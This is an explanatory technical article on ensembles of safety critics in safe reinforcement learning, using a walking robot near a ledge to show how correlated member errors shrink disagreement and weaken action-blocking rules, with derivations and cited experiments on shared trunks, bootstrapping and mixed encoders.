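# Correlated errors and lost diversity in ensembles of learned safety critics

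## What an ensemble of safety critics is and how its disagreement is used

In reinforcement learning, a robot or program learns by trial and error. It acts, observes the result and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A physical robot that falls or collides while learning can damage itself and whatever is nearby. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to keep such failures rare. One common tool is the safety critic, a neural network that predicts, before the machine acts, whether the action will lead to harm later. These predictions can be badly wrong in situations the training data did not cover, so engineers often train an ensemble, a group of critics that all do the same job, and treat disagreement among its members as a warning.

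For example, a robot might learn to walk on a flat floor, where it trips and slips often enough to record many falls but never comes near a ledge. Five safety critics check each step before the motors carry it out, and the robot takes the step only if their combined output is at most 0.4. Whether this check protects the robot at its first ledge depends on what the five networks output in a situation that none of their data describe.

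### How a safety critic learns

At each moment the robot is in a state *s* (its joint angles, speed and camera image) and takes an action *a*. The policy is the rule, usually another neural network, that picks the action for each state. The cost signal *c* is 1 if the step ends in a fall and 0 otherwise. A transition is a record of one step, containing the state, the action, the cost and the next state *s′*. The critic learns only from a collection of transitions. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less, and it is 0.9 for the walking robot.

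A safety critic estimates the discounted sum of future costs after action *a* in state *s*, with the policy choosing every action after that:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[c_0+\gamma c_1+\gamma^2 c_2+\dots\right]$$

A high value indicates danger. Because the attempt ends at the first fall, at most one of these costs can be 1, so the output can be read as a failure probability that gives less weight to later failures. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) defined its critic this way. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that with a discount of exactly 1, the value is the probability of ever failing. With a discount of 0.9, an inevitable fall scores 0.59 if it is five steps away and 0.35 if it is ten, so a threshold of 0.4 detects inevitable falls up to eight steps ahead.

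The value also depends on the policy that acts afterwards. A step beside a ledge is riskier if that policy is clumsy. Data from early, reckless policies would make even cautious actions look dangerous, so Srinivasan and colleagues trained their critic on behaviour that the critic was already restricting.

If the only question were whether a step ends in a fall, ordinary classification on labelled examples would do. The critic has to cover the steps that come after, and temporal-difference learning is the usual way to get there from single transitions. For each transition it builds a target:

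$$y = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\bar{Q}(s',a')$$

Here *a′* is the action that the policy picks in the next state, and $\bar{Q}$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which keeps the target *y* from changing abruptly during training. Training adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the squared difference between *Q(s, a)* and *y*. Suppose the critic outputs 0.10 for some step, the robot stays upright, and the copy outputs 0.30 for the next step. The target is 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27, so the critic's output moves up from 0.10 towards 0.27. If the robot falls, the target is 1. Over many passes through the data, high outputs spread backwards from each fall. Where a stumble always ends in a fall, the output approaches 1 for the last step, 0.9 for the step before it, and 0.81 for the one before that.

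The target combines the observed cost with a prediction for the next state, so any error in that prediction carries over into the target.

### Why one critic is unreliable on unseen states

Training adjusts the critic's output only at recorded transitions. At an unseen state, meaning a state or a pairing of state and action unlike any in the data, the output is whatever the fitted weights produce. At the ledge, the robot's joints and speed are the same as they were during thousands of harmless steps. Only the camera image differs, and no fall in the data occurred with an image like it. The critic could therefore easily predict a low risk, and perhaps is likely to.

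Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, measured how much less accurate a single critic becomes when conditions change. They trained the kind of critic that Srinivasan and colleagues introduced on robot manipulation tasks and scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe runs it flags and the share of safe runs it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. When a robot pulled the middle block out of a stack, the critic's score fell from 0.85 under familiar conditions to 0.66 after changes to the scene and the task set-up. When a real robot arm inserted a USB plug, relatively mild changes, distracting objects and rearranged cables, lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.58.

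A second problem affects even a critic whose errors average out to zero. A policy that selects actions with low predicted cost will tend to select ones whose cost the critic has underestimated, because underestimation is one reason a prediction is low. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which studies learning under safety constraints from a fixed dataset, gives this as the reason for using a more cautious measure of safety than a single estimate.

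A single critic can be made cautious. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained one critic to overestimate risk by adding a loss term that pushes its output up on actions the current policy would take and down on actions in the data. An ensemble instead provides a measure of uncertainty that varies from state to state.

### What an ensemble adds

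In the simplest ensemble, the members have the same architecture and training data and differ only in their random initial weights. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes such critics, trained on identical batches of transitions with different random seeds. The members may share a training target, or each may compute its own from its own next-state prediction. Either way, training brings their predictions closer together where there are transitions to fit. Elsewhere nothing directly forces them to agree, and designers hope that differences left over from the initial weights will show up as disagreement.

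The measure of those differences is the spread, the standard deviation of the members' predictions at one state and action. For *N* members with mean prediction *m*:

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(Q_i(s,a)-m(s,a)\bigr)^2}$$

Engineers read a large spread as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more of it. Chance in the environment also causes uncertainty, which remains however much data there is. *C-MCTS* (2023), a planning method with an ensemble of safety critics, lists both as sources of critic error, but the spread is meant to track only epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a loose floor tile makes the robot fall on three steps out of ten. With enough transitions on that tile, all five critics output about 0.3 and the spread is close to zero, although nobody can predict whether the next step will end in a fall.

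There is some direct evidence that disagreement among critics responds to missing data. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, removed a region of the training data, retrained their cost critics and checked whether disagreement identified the missing region. It did so better than in control ensembles trained on the same amount of data, with an area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect detection) that was higher by 0.168 and 0.099. These gains are real but modest, and the test measured where disagreement rises, not how wrong the critics are there.

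### Four rules for blocking an action

A filter has to turn the critics' outputs into one decision. Suppose the robot's five critics output 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 at some step. The mean is 0.30 and the spread is 0.17. The upper bound is the mean plus *k* times the spread, which is 0.47 when *k* = 1.

| Rule | Block the action if | Value at this step | Result at threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
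| Mean | *m* > 0.4 | 0.30 | allowed |
| Upper bound | *m* + *k*σ > 0.4 | 0.47 | blocked |
| Maximum | highest *Q<sub>i</sub>* > 0.4 | 0.60 | blocked |
| Minimum | lowest *Q<sub>i</sub>* > 0.4 | 0.10 | allowed |

The same outputs give opposite decisions because each rule rests on a different assumption about the members' errors. The mean rule works if the errors roughly cancel, with some members too high and others too low. It does not use the spread, and four low outputs can outweigh a single correct alarm.

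*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) used the upper bound as a cautious cost estimate. The bound still holds if the members' estimates are too low on average, provided that the shortfall is no bigger than *k* times the spread. So the spread has to grow wherever the average error grows. A larger *k* gives more margin but also rules out more safe actions.

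The maximum rule blocks a dangerous action if even one member correctly flags it. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the maximum over four cost critics so that a single underestimate is less likely to let a dangerous action through. The rule also causes more false alarms. If each of five critics wrongly flagged 5% of safe actions, independently of the others, the maximum rule would block about 23% of them.

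The minimum rule blocks only when every member is above the threshold, which makes sense if false alarms are the main worry and each member can be relied on to catch real danger. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) calls the minimum, mean and maximum rules optimistic, realist and pessimistic, but its formulas swap the minimum and maximum because a high value there means safe.

Some designs set a separate threshold for the spread. Shithil and Liu block an action if either the predicted risk or the uncertainty is too high, though they estimate uncertainty with a single specially trained critic instead of an ensemble. *C-MCTS*, by contrast, ignores the prediction when the spread is large. A builder who does this still has to decide what the machine should do without the prediction.

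A threshold guarantees little. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a survey by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), distinguishes constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that the system only encourages. A limit of 0.4 on predicted failure is the second kind only if the critics are right, and nobody has checked whether they are right at an unseen state.

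### What happens after a block

When an action is blocked, the robot still has to do something, and the simplest option is to choose another action. Srinivasan and colleagues set the blocked action's probability to zero and draw again from the policy. Bharadhwaj and colleagues allow up to 100 draws and execute the one with the lowest predicted cost among those that pass, or among all the draws if none passes. Searching many candidates for the lowest prediction also tends to select actions whose cost the critic has underestimated.

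A second answer is a recovery policy, a separate policy used only to return the robot to safety. Thananjeyan and colleagues train theirs to minimise the safety critic's output, and it takes control whenever the ordinary policy proposes an action that the critic scores above the threshold. At the ledge, it might walk the robot backwards. But the recovery policy is trained on the same critic that triggers it, so if the critic is wrong about the ledge, the recovery policy can be wrong too. Shithil and Liu reduce this dependence by training the recovery policy on human demonstrations (200 for the USB task), though the reward still comes from the critic's predicted risk.

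The third response is to abort the attempt and have a person or a reset policy return the machine to a starting position. This is the slowest of the three responses, but the safest when the critics' predictions are unreliable.

An ensemble can also be used earlier, while the policy is being trained. Hou and colleagues add the critics' disagreement to the penalty for an action when they update the policy, then discard all the critics after training. The deployed robot has no critics to block unsafe actions, so the policy must already have learned to avoid them.

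### When all five agree

Suppose the robot now reaches the ledge, and the critics output 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.06 for the step that would take it over the edge. The mean is 0.05, the spread is below 0.01, and the highest output is 0.06, so all four rules allow the step. A separate limit on the spread would also allow it, unless the limit were extremely strict.

The true risk of the step is the same for every member, so the spread of the predictions equals the spread of the errors. An error that all five share shifts the mean but does not change the spread. If each critic missed 30% of dangerous states independently of the others, all five would miss about one dangerous state in 400. If their errors coincided completely, all five would miss the same 30%, and four of the five networks would add nothing.

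The experiments of Shithil and Liu give some reason to worry about the second case. Under familiar conditions, the ensemble they tested flagged more of the unsafe runs than the single critic did in all three tasks: 86% against 77% with the blocks, 39% against 23% in carrying a nut to a peg, and 82% against 58% with the USB plug. Under changed conditions, which are what people build ensembles for, the advantage disappeared: 63% against 61%, 34% against 38%, and 43% against 51%. However, the ensemble still had the better balanced accuracy because it passed more of the safe runs, and a lower threshold would have turned some of that into extra alarms. It was also a baseline in a paper that proposes a rival method.

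Hou and colleagues warn that agreement "can reflect shared bias", because all five critics could be wrong in the same way.

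## Why members agree where there are no data

In a real ensemble, the members' errors are partly correlated, and the error correlation ρ measures how strongly. At ρ = 0 the errors are independent, and at ρ = 1 all members make the same error at every unseen state. As ρ rises, the mean prediction gets worse and the spread between members gets smaller.

### What correlation does to the mean and the spread

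Let $e_i$ be the error of member *i* at an unseen state, meaning its prediction minus the true discounted cost. Suppose that across unseen states these errors average to zero, that each has variance *v*, and that each pair has correlation ρ and therefore covariance ρ*v*. The error of the mean prediction is the average of the *N* errors. Its variance is the sum of *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, divided by *N*²:

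$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{Nv+N(N-1)\rho v}{N^2}=v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

Since the spread of the predictions equals the spread of the errors, the squared spread is the average squared error minus the squared error of the mean. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]=v-v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)=v(1-\rho)\,\frac{N-1}{N}$$

Statisticians usually divide by *N* − 1 instead of *N* when they compute a spread. That removes the last factor and leaves *v*(1 − ρ), the version used from here on.

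For five members with *v* = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the variance of the mean's error is 0.92, so the typical error (root mean square) is 0.96, hardly better than the 1.00 of a single member. The expected squared spread is 0.1, which gives a typical spread of 0.32, or 0.28 with the divisor *N*. Since 1/0.92 = 1.09, averaging the five members reduces the error variance only as much as averaging 1.09 independent ones would. The table gives the same quantities for other correlations.

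| Error correlation | Typical error of the mean | Typical spread | Error divided by spread | Equivalent independent members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.10 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 3.03 | 1.09 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 9.96 | 1.01 |

The fourth column gives the *k* that the upper bound needs to cover a typical error. With *k* = 1, the bound covers errors up to more than twice the typical size if errors are independent, but only up to a third of the typical size at ρ = 0.9. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the spread has its typical value, the true cost exceeds this bound at about 1% of unseen states with independent errors and at about 37% when ρ = 0.9.

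Adding members barely reduces the error. Going from five members to fifty would lower the typical error only from 0.96 to 0.95, and no number of members is equivalent to more than 1/ρ = 1.11 independent ones. A larger ensemble does measure the spread more precisely. If errors are normally distributed, the measured spread at a given state has about a 9% chance of being less than half its typical value with five members, and a negligible chance with fifty. But the spread reflects only *v*(1 − ρ), so measuring it more precisely doesn't measure the shared error.

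The formulas also hold without equal variances and correlations if *v* is the average variance and ρ*v* the average covariance. The assumption that errors average to zero matters more, because a constant underestimate shared by all members does not change the spread. The value of ρ depends on the states as well as the ensemble. The errors of the same five critics can have a low correlation on slightly unusual floors and a correlation close to 1 at ledges.

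*Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) models each member's error as the sum of a common term, which comes from noise in the shared training data, and an individual term, which comes from the member's initial weights and the order of its data. Averaging shrinks only the individual terms. In the notation above, the common term has variance ρ*v* and each individual term has variance (1 − ρ)*v*. At a ledge, the way all the networks extrapolate is a more important source of common error than noisy data.

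### The shared extrapolation

Very wide networks are useful here because the result of training them has a closed form. The formula depends on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training update on one input changes the output at another. Suppose an update on a step across the flat floor raises a critic's output for that step by 0.0100 and its output for the step over the ledge by 0.0095. The kernel between the two inputs is then 0.95 times the kernel of the floor step with itself. The kernel is the dot product of two gradients, Θ(*x*, *x′*) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x′*), where *f* is the critic's output, *x* is a state and action, and the gradients are with respect to the network's weights.

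An ordinary network's kernel depends on the random initial weights and changes during training. Both effects fade as the layers get wider, and at infinite width the architecture alone determines the kernel. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) applies this result to ensembles of critics. At infinite width, all members have the same kernel and differ only in their initial weights.

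It is easiest to start with ordinary regression, where the targets are fixed labels. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, give the formula for a fully trained wide network. After a rearrangement, it reads:

$$f_i(x)=\underbrace{A(x)\,Y}_{\text{shared extrapolation}}+\underbrace{f_i^{0}(x)-A(x)\,f_i^{0}(X)}_{\text{remainder of member }i},\qquad A(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$$

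*X* stands for the recorded inputs, *Y* for their labels, and $f_i^0$ for the function that member *i* computed before training. *A*(*x*) is a list of weights, one per recorded input. Only the kernel determines these weights, so they are the same in every member. The shared extrapolation is the sum of the recorded labels, weighted by *A*(*x*). The remainder is the member's initial output at *x* minus the sum of its initial outputs on the recorded inputs, weighted in the same way.

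Suppose the only data point is a harmless step on the flat floor, labeled 0.05, and the relative kernel between that step and the ledge step is 0.95. The shared extrapolation at the ledge is then 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.048. One member happened to start with outputs of 0.021 on the floor and 0.030 at the ledge. Its remainder is 0.030 − 0.95 × 0.021 = 0.010, so it ends up at 0.058. Another started with −0.004 and −0.012, so its remainder is −0.008 and it ends up at 0.039. After rounding, these are the highest and lowest of the five outputs that let the robot walk over the edge in the earlier example. The true cost of the ledge step is 1, so both members are wrong by about 0.95, while they differ from each other by only 0.02.

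The remainder is zero at every recorded input, which is why members agree on their training data. Elsewhere it averages to zero over random initial weights, so the mean of a large ensemble is the shared extrapolation and the spread is the standard deviation of the remainders. The labels *Y* do not appear in the remainder, so they do not affect the spread. If two datasets had identical states and actions, but the steps most like the ledge step were harmless in one and costly in the other, the two ensembles would give opposite predictions at the ledge with exactly the same spread.

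Safety critics learn from targets that contain predictions, so the regression formula does not apply to them directly. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) derives the corresponding result for wide networks that learn by temporal differences, each from its own targets. The weights are more complicated because every recorded step links the output at one state to γ times the output at the next. The ensemble mean is still a weighted sum of the recorded rewards, or costs for a safety critic, and the formula for the variance contains no rewards. The walking robot's critic drops the next-state prediction from its target after a fall, so its variance does depend on where falls happened. Even then, the formula has no term for the extrapolation error.

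The spread can still be meaningful. In a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model with similar formulas, the uncertainty also depends on where the data lie and not on the labels. That uncertainty is accurate if the true function resembles a typical draw from the prior, the distribution of functions that the model assumes before it has any data. The untrained networks play a similar role in an ensemble. But engineers choose initial weights to make training run smoothly, and nobody has reason to think that the true risk of falling resembles an untrained network. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) noted in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the initial weights both act as a prior and affect training. Their remedy, which adds a fixed random function to each member, is described in a later section.

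*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that, for networks that fit a fixed dataset exactly, the ensemble variance is the square of the initialisation scale times a factor that does not include the true uncertainty. Doubling the scale doubles the spread, even though the data and the danger are unchanged. The spread can therefore be far too small or far too large. In Young's experiments, the measured variance matched the formula with a median relative error of 1.9%.

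### Why resampling the data does not help

Since the shared extrapolation comes from shared data, an obvious remedy is to give each member different data. The bootstrap does this by sampling the recorded transitions with replacement to make a new dataset for each member, so some transitions appear several times and others not at all. A sample of the original size contains about 63% of the distinct transitions on average, as *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) notes. The weighted sum of labels then differs between members, and the spread includes those differences. If the data held exactly one fall from a ledge, each member would have about a 37% chance of training without it, and members trained with that fall would probably disagree with the others at the next ledge.

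If a walking robot has never been near a ledge, no bootstrap resample of its data can contain one. Bootstrapping shows how much an extrapolation depends on which recorded transitions a member received. If nearly all upright, steady steps in the data were harmless, the same is true in every resample, so every member extrapolates from the same evidence.

In Young's minimal example, all training data come from location 0, where the labels are coin flips. The label at location 1 is a hidden bit that has no influence on those flips. No number of labels from location 0 reduces the one bit of uncertainty about location 1, but a single observation at location 1 removes it. Resampling the data doesn't help, because it only reuses the same coin flips. When a small fraction η of the data comes from location 1, Young finds that a dataset helps very little until it has about 1/η points. By analogy, if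 one step in 10,000 is near a ledge, a few hundred steps are almost useless for learning about ledges, even with resampling.

Even the differences the bootstrap does create seem fairly small. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) splits a bootstrap estimate of uncertainty into one part from randomness in training and another from the sampling of data, and the training part dominated in its experiments. The bootstrap also leaves each network with fewer distinct examples to train on. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* gives this as a reason why the bootstrap sometimes hurts neural networks, and uses the full dataset for every member.

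Bootstrapping is more clearly useful when labels are noisy. For linear models, *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) proves that an ensemble with both random prior functions and bootstrapping can match the correct Bayesian answer, while leaving out the bootstrap causes an error that depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. This is a good reason to resample if falls on the loose floor tile are partly due to chance, but resampling doesn't help with a hazard that is absent from the data.

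### When no recorded step was costly

Suppose now that the robot learned to walk from careful demonstrations and never fell. Every recorded cost is zero, so the shared extrapolation is a weighted sum of zeros, which is zero at every state, including the ledge. Temporal-difference learning does not correct this, because a critic that outputs zero everywhere matches every target exactly (0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0), so its training loss is already minimal. Resampling the data for each member does not help either, because every resample contains only zero costs.

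Osband and colleagues pointed out that an agent that has only observed zero reward will not predict a positive one, however many members its ensemble has and however it resamples the data. They showed this with a regression on eleven evenly spaced points, where the label was 5 at the rightmost point and 0 at the other ten. The networks had two hidden layers of 20 units. An ensemble whose members differed only in their initial weights had almost no spread anywhere, even far outside the data. A bootstrapped ensemble had a wide spread to the right of the data, where the prediction depends heavily on the one high point, but almost none to the left, beyond the zeros.

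In their setting, the agent explores too little, because it has no reason to visit new places where it predicts no reward. A safety critic that predicts no cost in new places has the opposite effect, because it lets the agent enter them. The original walking robot has much the same problem at the ledge, even though its data include falls. Those falls correspond to the high point on the right, so bootstrapped critics may well disagree about a step that looks like the start of a stumble. The ledge is on the left, beyond the zeros, because the robot approaches it with an ordinary, steady step.

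Wide-network theory predicts slightly more disagreement here than the experiment showed, because each member keeps a remainder of its initial function even when all labels are zero. That remainder may be too small to matter. If the members' initial outputs vary by about 0.02, as in the example with one floor step, the spread at the ledge will be about as small, and *k* would have to be about 20 for the upper bound to reach the threshold of 0.4.

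Careful data collection makes this situation more likely. When a critic restricts the behaviour it learns from, as in Srinivasan et al., a better restriction probably leaves fewer falls in the new data.

### How far the argument carries to real networks

Zanger and colleagues list the idealisations behind their formula. The layers are infinitely wide, training takes infinitely small steps on the full dataset, and the data and policy stay fixed. The target does not use a slowly updated copy of the critic, although most practical systems do. Training also has to converge, which temporal-difference learning does not always do. Perhaps most importantly, the kernel stays fixed, whereas a real network's kernel changes as the network learns new features from its data. The theory does not show whether members would learn different features and disagree more than the formula predicts, or learn the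 same features and disagree less.

Finite width adds some disagreement between members. Kobayashi and colleagues show that each member has a slightly different kernel and so extrapolates the labels slightly differently, which adds terms to the variance that shrink in proportion to 1/width. They proved this for networks with one hidden layer, and ensembles of 100 deeper networks followed the same pattern on two datasets of small images. One of the added terms depends on the labels, so the spread of a finite-width ensemble contains some information about how uncertain the extrapolation is. However, that term vanishes when every label is zero, which is the case where it would be most useful to a safety critic.

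There is also evidence that the spread of real critics can be used to find gaps in the data. Zanger and colleagues trained 128 critics on a chain of states in which the recorded behaviour never used one of the two actions. The spread was high where the policy under evaluation was likely to take the untried action later. This agrees with the missing-region test by Hou and colleagues, but neither result shows whether the spread grows as the error grows.

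Ensemble members can agree where there are no data and still be wrong, though most of the evidence comes from models that are not safety critics. *Position* (2025) shows an ensemble on synthetic data where regularisation, a training penalty on complicated functions, kept all members away from the true function in one region, so their spread there stayed low. The same happened on a real dataset. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) examined five networks, trained from different random seeds, that predict features of future observations. Their disagreement correlated with their error at 0.678 in situations typical of the task policy. In situations that arose from random behaviour, the correlation was 0.027, too close to zero to conclude anything. The predicted futures also drifted towards the training data and away from what happened, as one would expect if all five networks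 extrapolated from familiar situations.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) measures the mismatch in networks that predict a robot's motion. Even when the members trained separately, from different initial weights and with the data in a different order, their errors 100 steps ahead were 5.2 times as large as the spread implied. A one-standard-deviation interval contained the truth 15% of the time, instead of the expected 68%. Under the assumptions of the formulas above, a ratio of 5.2 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.96. Multiplying the spread by a correction factor for each prediction horizon worked fairly well on the published model, but the same kind of correction succeeded in only 17 of 36 cases on a model that had never trained on the test episodes.

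## Choosing which parts of the network the members share

Five separate critics need five times the memory of one. If they read camera images, most of the memory and computing goes into the layers that turn pixels into features, the numbers the last layers use to calculate the risk. Sharing the feature layers among the members saves a great deal of memory and computing, but any mistake in those layers then reaches every member.

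### Six designs, from cheapest to dearest

The design that needs the least compute has one trunk, a shared stack of layers that computes the features, and a separate output head for each member. A head can be as small as a single vector of weights applied to the output of the trunk's last layer.

A Batch Ensemble shares the weight matrix *W* of every layer but rescales it for each member. Member *i* has two short vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$, and uses the matrix

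$$W_i = W\circ r_i s_i^{\top}$$

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The product $r_i s_i^{\top}$ has rank one, so this is called rank-one modulation.

A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network is a single network with first and last layers wide enough to take five inputs side by side and return five predictions. During training, each input slot holds a different transition, so the network has to learn five separate mappings through the same middle layers. When the robot is walking, every slot holds the same current state and proposed action, and the five outputs serve as the members' predictions.

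For camera images, engineers often start from a pretrained encoder, a large network that has already learned useful features from other images. They freeze its weights and train a small separate network on its features for each member. The encoder runs once per image, however many members there are.

Fully separate networks share no weights. The most resource-intensive design also gives them different architectures or encoders, so the builder has to tune several designs and run every encoder on every image.

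The table compares five-member ensembles for a critic with 50 inputs and three hidden layers of 256 units, leaving out the small bias terms.

| Design | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| One critic, for comparison | 144,000 |
| Five heads on one trunk | 145,000 |
| Batch Ensemble | 152,000 |
| MIMO network | 196,000 |
| Five separate networks | 721,000 |

### How a shared trunk makes errors common

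Suppose a trunk turns each state and action into two features. A step on the flat floor becomes (1.00, 0.50) and the step over the ledge becomes (1.00, 0.52). Three linear heads, which each output a weighted sum of the features, have all learned to predict a risk of 0.05 for the floor step.

| Head | Weights | Output on the floor | Output at the ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.00, 0.10) | 0.050 | 0.052 |
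| B | (0.30, −0.50) | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| C | (−0.45, 1.00) | 0.050 | 0.070 |

The heads have very different weights, yet their spread at the ledge is only 0.012. A linear head's output changes between the floor step and the ledge step by 0.02 times its second weight. That weight would have to exceed 17.5 to raise the output at the ledge above the threshold of 0.4, and no recorded fall would push it that high during training. If the two steps had identical feature vectors, any head, linear or not, would give them the same output. A penalty that pushes the heads apart, described in a later section, could then increase their disagreement at the ledge only by increasing it equally at the floor.

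A trunk may well produce such similar features, because it is trained to predict the recorded falls and the depth of the ground ahead never helped with that. A frozen encoder was trained on other images and might preserve the difference, but if it doesn't, training on the robot's data won't restore it.

A member with its own trunk might map the floor step to (0.5, 1.0) and the ledge step to (1.0, 0.4). With weights of 0.3 and −0.1, it would output 0.05 on the floor and 0.26 at the ledge. The ledge output is still too low, but it would add to the spread. Separate trunks allow members to disagree but don't guarantee it, because all the members still extrapolate from the same data.

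*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* tested a published robot model with five heads on one trunk. At 100 steps ahead, the model's one-standard-deviation interval contained the true value 4.6% of the time, instead of the expected 68%. The shared trunk does not fully explain this shortfall, because the model also feeds the mean of the five predictions back to every head at each step, and letting each head continue from its own prediction raised the figure to 33%. The test covered one robot with one gait, so it does not show how the five heads would behave in a new kind of situation.

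### Cheap and full ensembles in locomotion and ant mazes

Ghasemipour and colleagues compared output heads, Batch Ensembles and MIMO networks with separate networks. Their critics predict reward, and the policy learns from a fixed dataset by maximising the mean prediction minus *k* times the spread. This lower bound on reward serves the same purpose as the upper bound on cost. In every version, each member learned from a separate target, as the next section discusses.

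They measured training speed on one graphics processor, relative to a single critic.

| Design | Speed with 4 members | Speed with 64 members |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one trunk | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| MIMO network | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Batch Ensemble | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Separate networks | 0.64 | 0.11 |

Training four separate networks took about 1.6 times as long as training one, so sharing parts of the network saves little time in an ensemble that small. With 64 members, the version with separate heads ran eight times as fast as separate networks. Batch Ensembles store few weights, but they are slower than MIMO networks because each policy update needs a separate pass through the network for each member.

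On simulated locomotion tasks, four-member ensembles that share parts of the network were competitive with established methods, and Batch Ensembles did best among them. But these tasks are probably a weak test of the spread between members. The recorded behaviour resembles demonstrations that a policy can largely copy, and increasing the number of separate networks from 4 to 64 made no noticeable difference.

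The ant mazes are harder. A four-legged robot has to cross a maze from corner to corner, using recordings of runs along arbitrary paths, and is rewarded only near the goal. The policy therefore has to join pieces of different recordings. With separate networks and the best settings, 4 members scored 83 out of 100 on both medium-maze datasets, and 47 and 58 on the two large-maze datasets. With 64 members, the scores rose to about 89 and 90 on the medium maze and 71 and 73 on the large one. The ensembles that shared parts of the network failed for most settings at both sizes. The search covered eight combinations of settings, including *k* = 4 and *k* = 8, with two random seeds for each shared design and five for separate networks.

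The running speeds should carry over to cost critics, which can have the same layers. The argument about shared features should also carry over, since it does not depend on whether the critics predict reward or cost. The maze reward resembles the cost of a fall, because both occur once and end the attempt.

The maze scores are harder to apply to safety filters. An ant needs useful predictions along a whole route, while a safety filter only needs each prediction to fall on the correct side of a threshold. An ensemble with shared parameters could therefore fail in the maze because its mean is poor or its training is unstable, even if its spread is adequate. The scores do not separate these causes from inadequate spread.

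Image classification provides more direct evidence about the spread. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained networks on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. They measured disagreement by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all members assign the same probabilities. The divergence was 0.277 for separate networks and 0.010 for the Batch Ensemble. Separate networks were also better at distinguishing the unfamiliar images, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.924, compared with 0.888 for the Batch Ensemble and about the same, 0.893, for a single network. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the Batch Ensemble's four members had almost parallel weight vectors and made nearly identical predictions.

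Zamyatin and colleagues point out that the original Batch Ensemble experiments used larger networks and trained them for 250 to 375 passes through the data, compared with 75 in their own main test. Longer training might produce more diverse members, but the original experiments did not measure diversity.

MIMO networks struggle to fit more than two members in one network, according to reports cited in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper proposes a design that explicitly models the shared knowledge and each member's part, and notes that there is little evidence for computationally efficient ensembles in learning from fixed datasets.

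### Mixing encoders in a vision-based filter

Tabbara and Sibai (2024), in *Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters*, tested whether different encoders make an ensemble better at recognising dangerous driving. They used DeepAccident, a dataset of simulated crashes and safe drives with 57,000 labelled frames from cameras on the car. They labelled an action as unsafe if it occurred in the five frames before a collision.

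Tabbara and Sibai used two frozen encoders: CLIP, which was trained to match internet images with text, and VC1, which was trained on images that included robotics and first-person video. On top of each encoder, they trained small safety filters by three methods. iDBF and SABLAS learn a region of safe states and block actions that would lead out of it, while DH directly learns a boundary between safe and unsafe actions. These filters do much the same job as safety critics, but they do not estimate discounted future cost. For each pair of encoder and method, they trained five filters with different initial weights and training settings.

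The table gives balanced accuracy on actions when the filters decide by majority vote, with ties counting as unsafe.

| Training method | CLIP only | VC1 only | Both encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| iDBF | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| SABLAS | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| DH | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| All three | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Ensembles with mixed encoders did better than those with a single encoder, except with DH, whose filters blocked most safe actions with either encoder. For iDBF and SABLAS, voting improved on the average member by 0.05 to 0.06 when the ensemble included both encoders, and by at most 0.03 when all the filters used the same one.

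The mixed ensembles also had twice as many members, which could explain some of the gain. Size probably does not explain all of it, because fifteen VC1 filters trained by all three methods scored 0.76, no better than ten mixed filters trained by iDBF or SABLAS alone. However, five of those fifteen used the weak DH method, which may have offset any benefit from the larger size.

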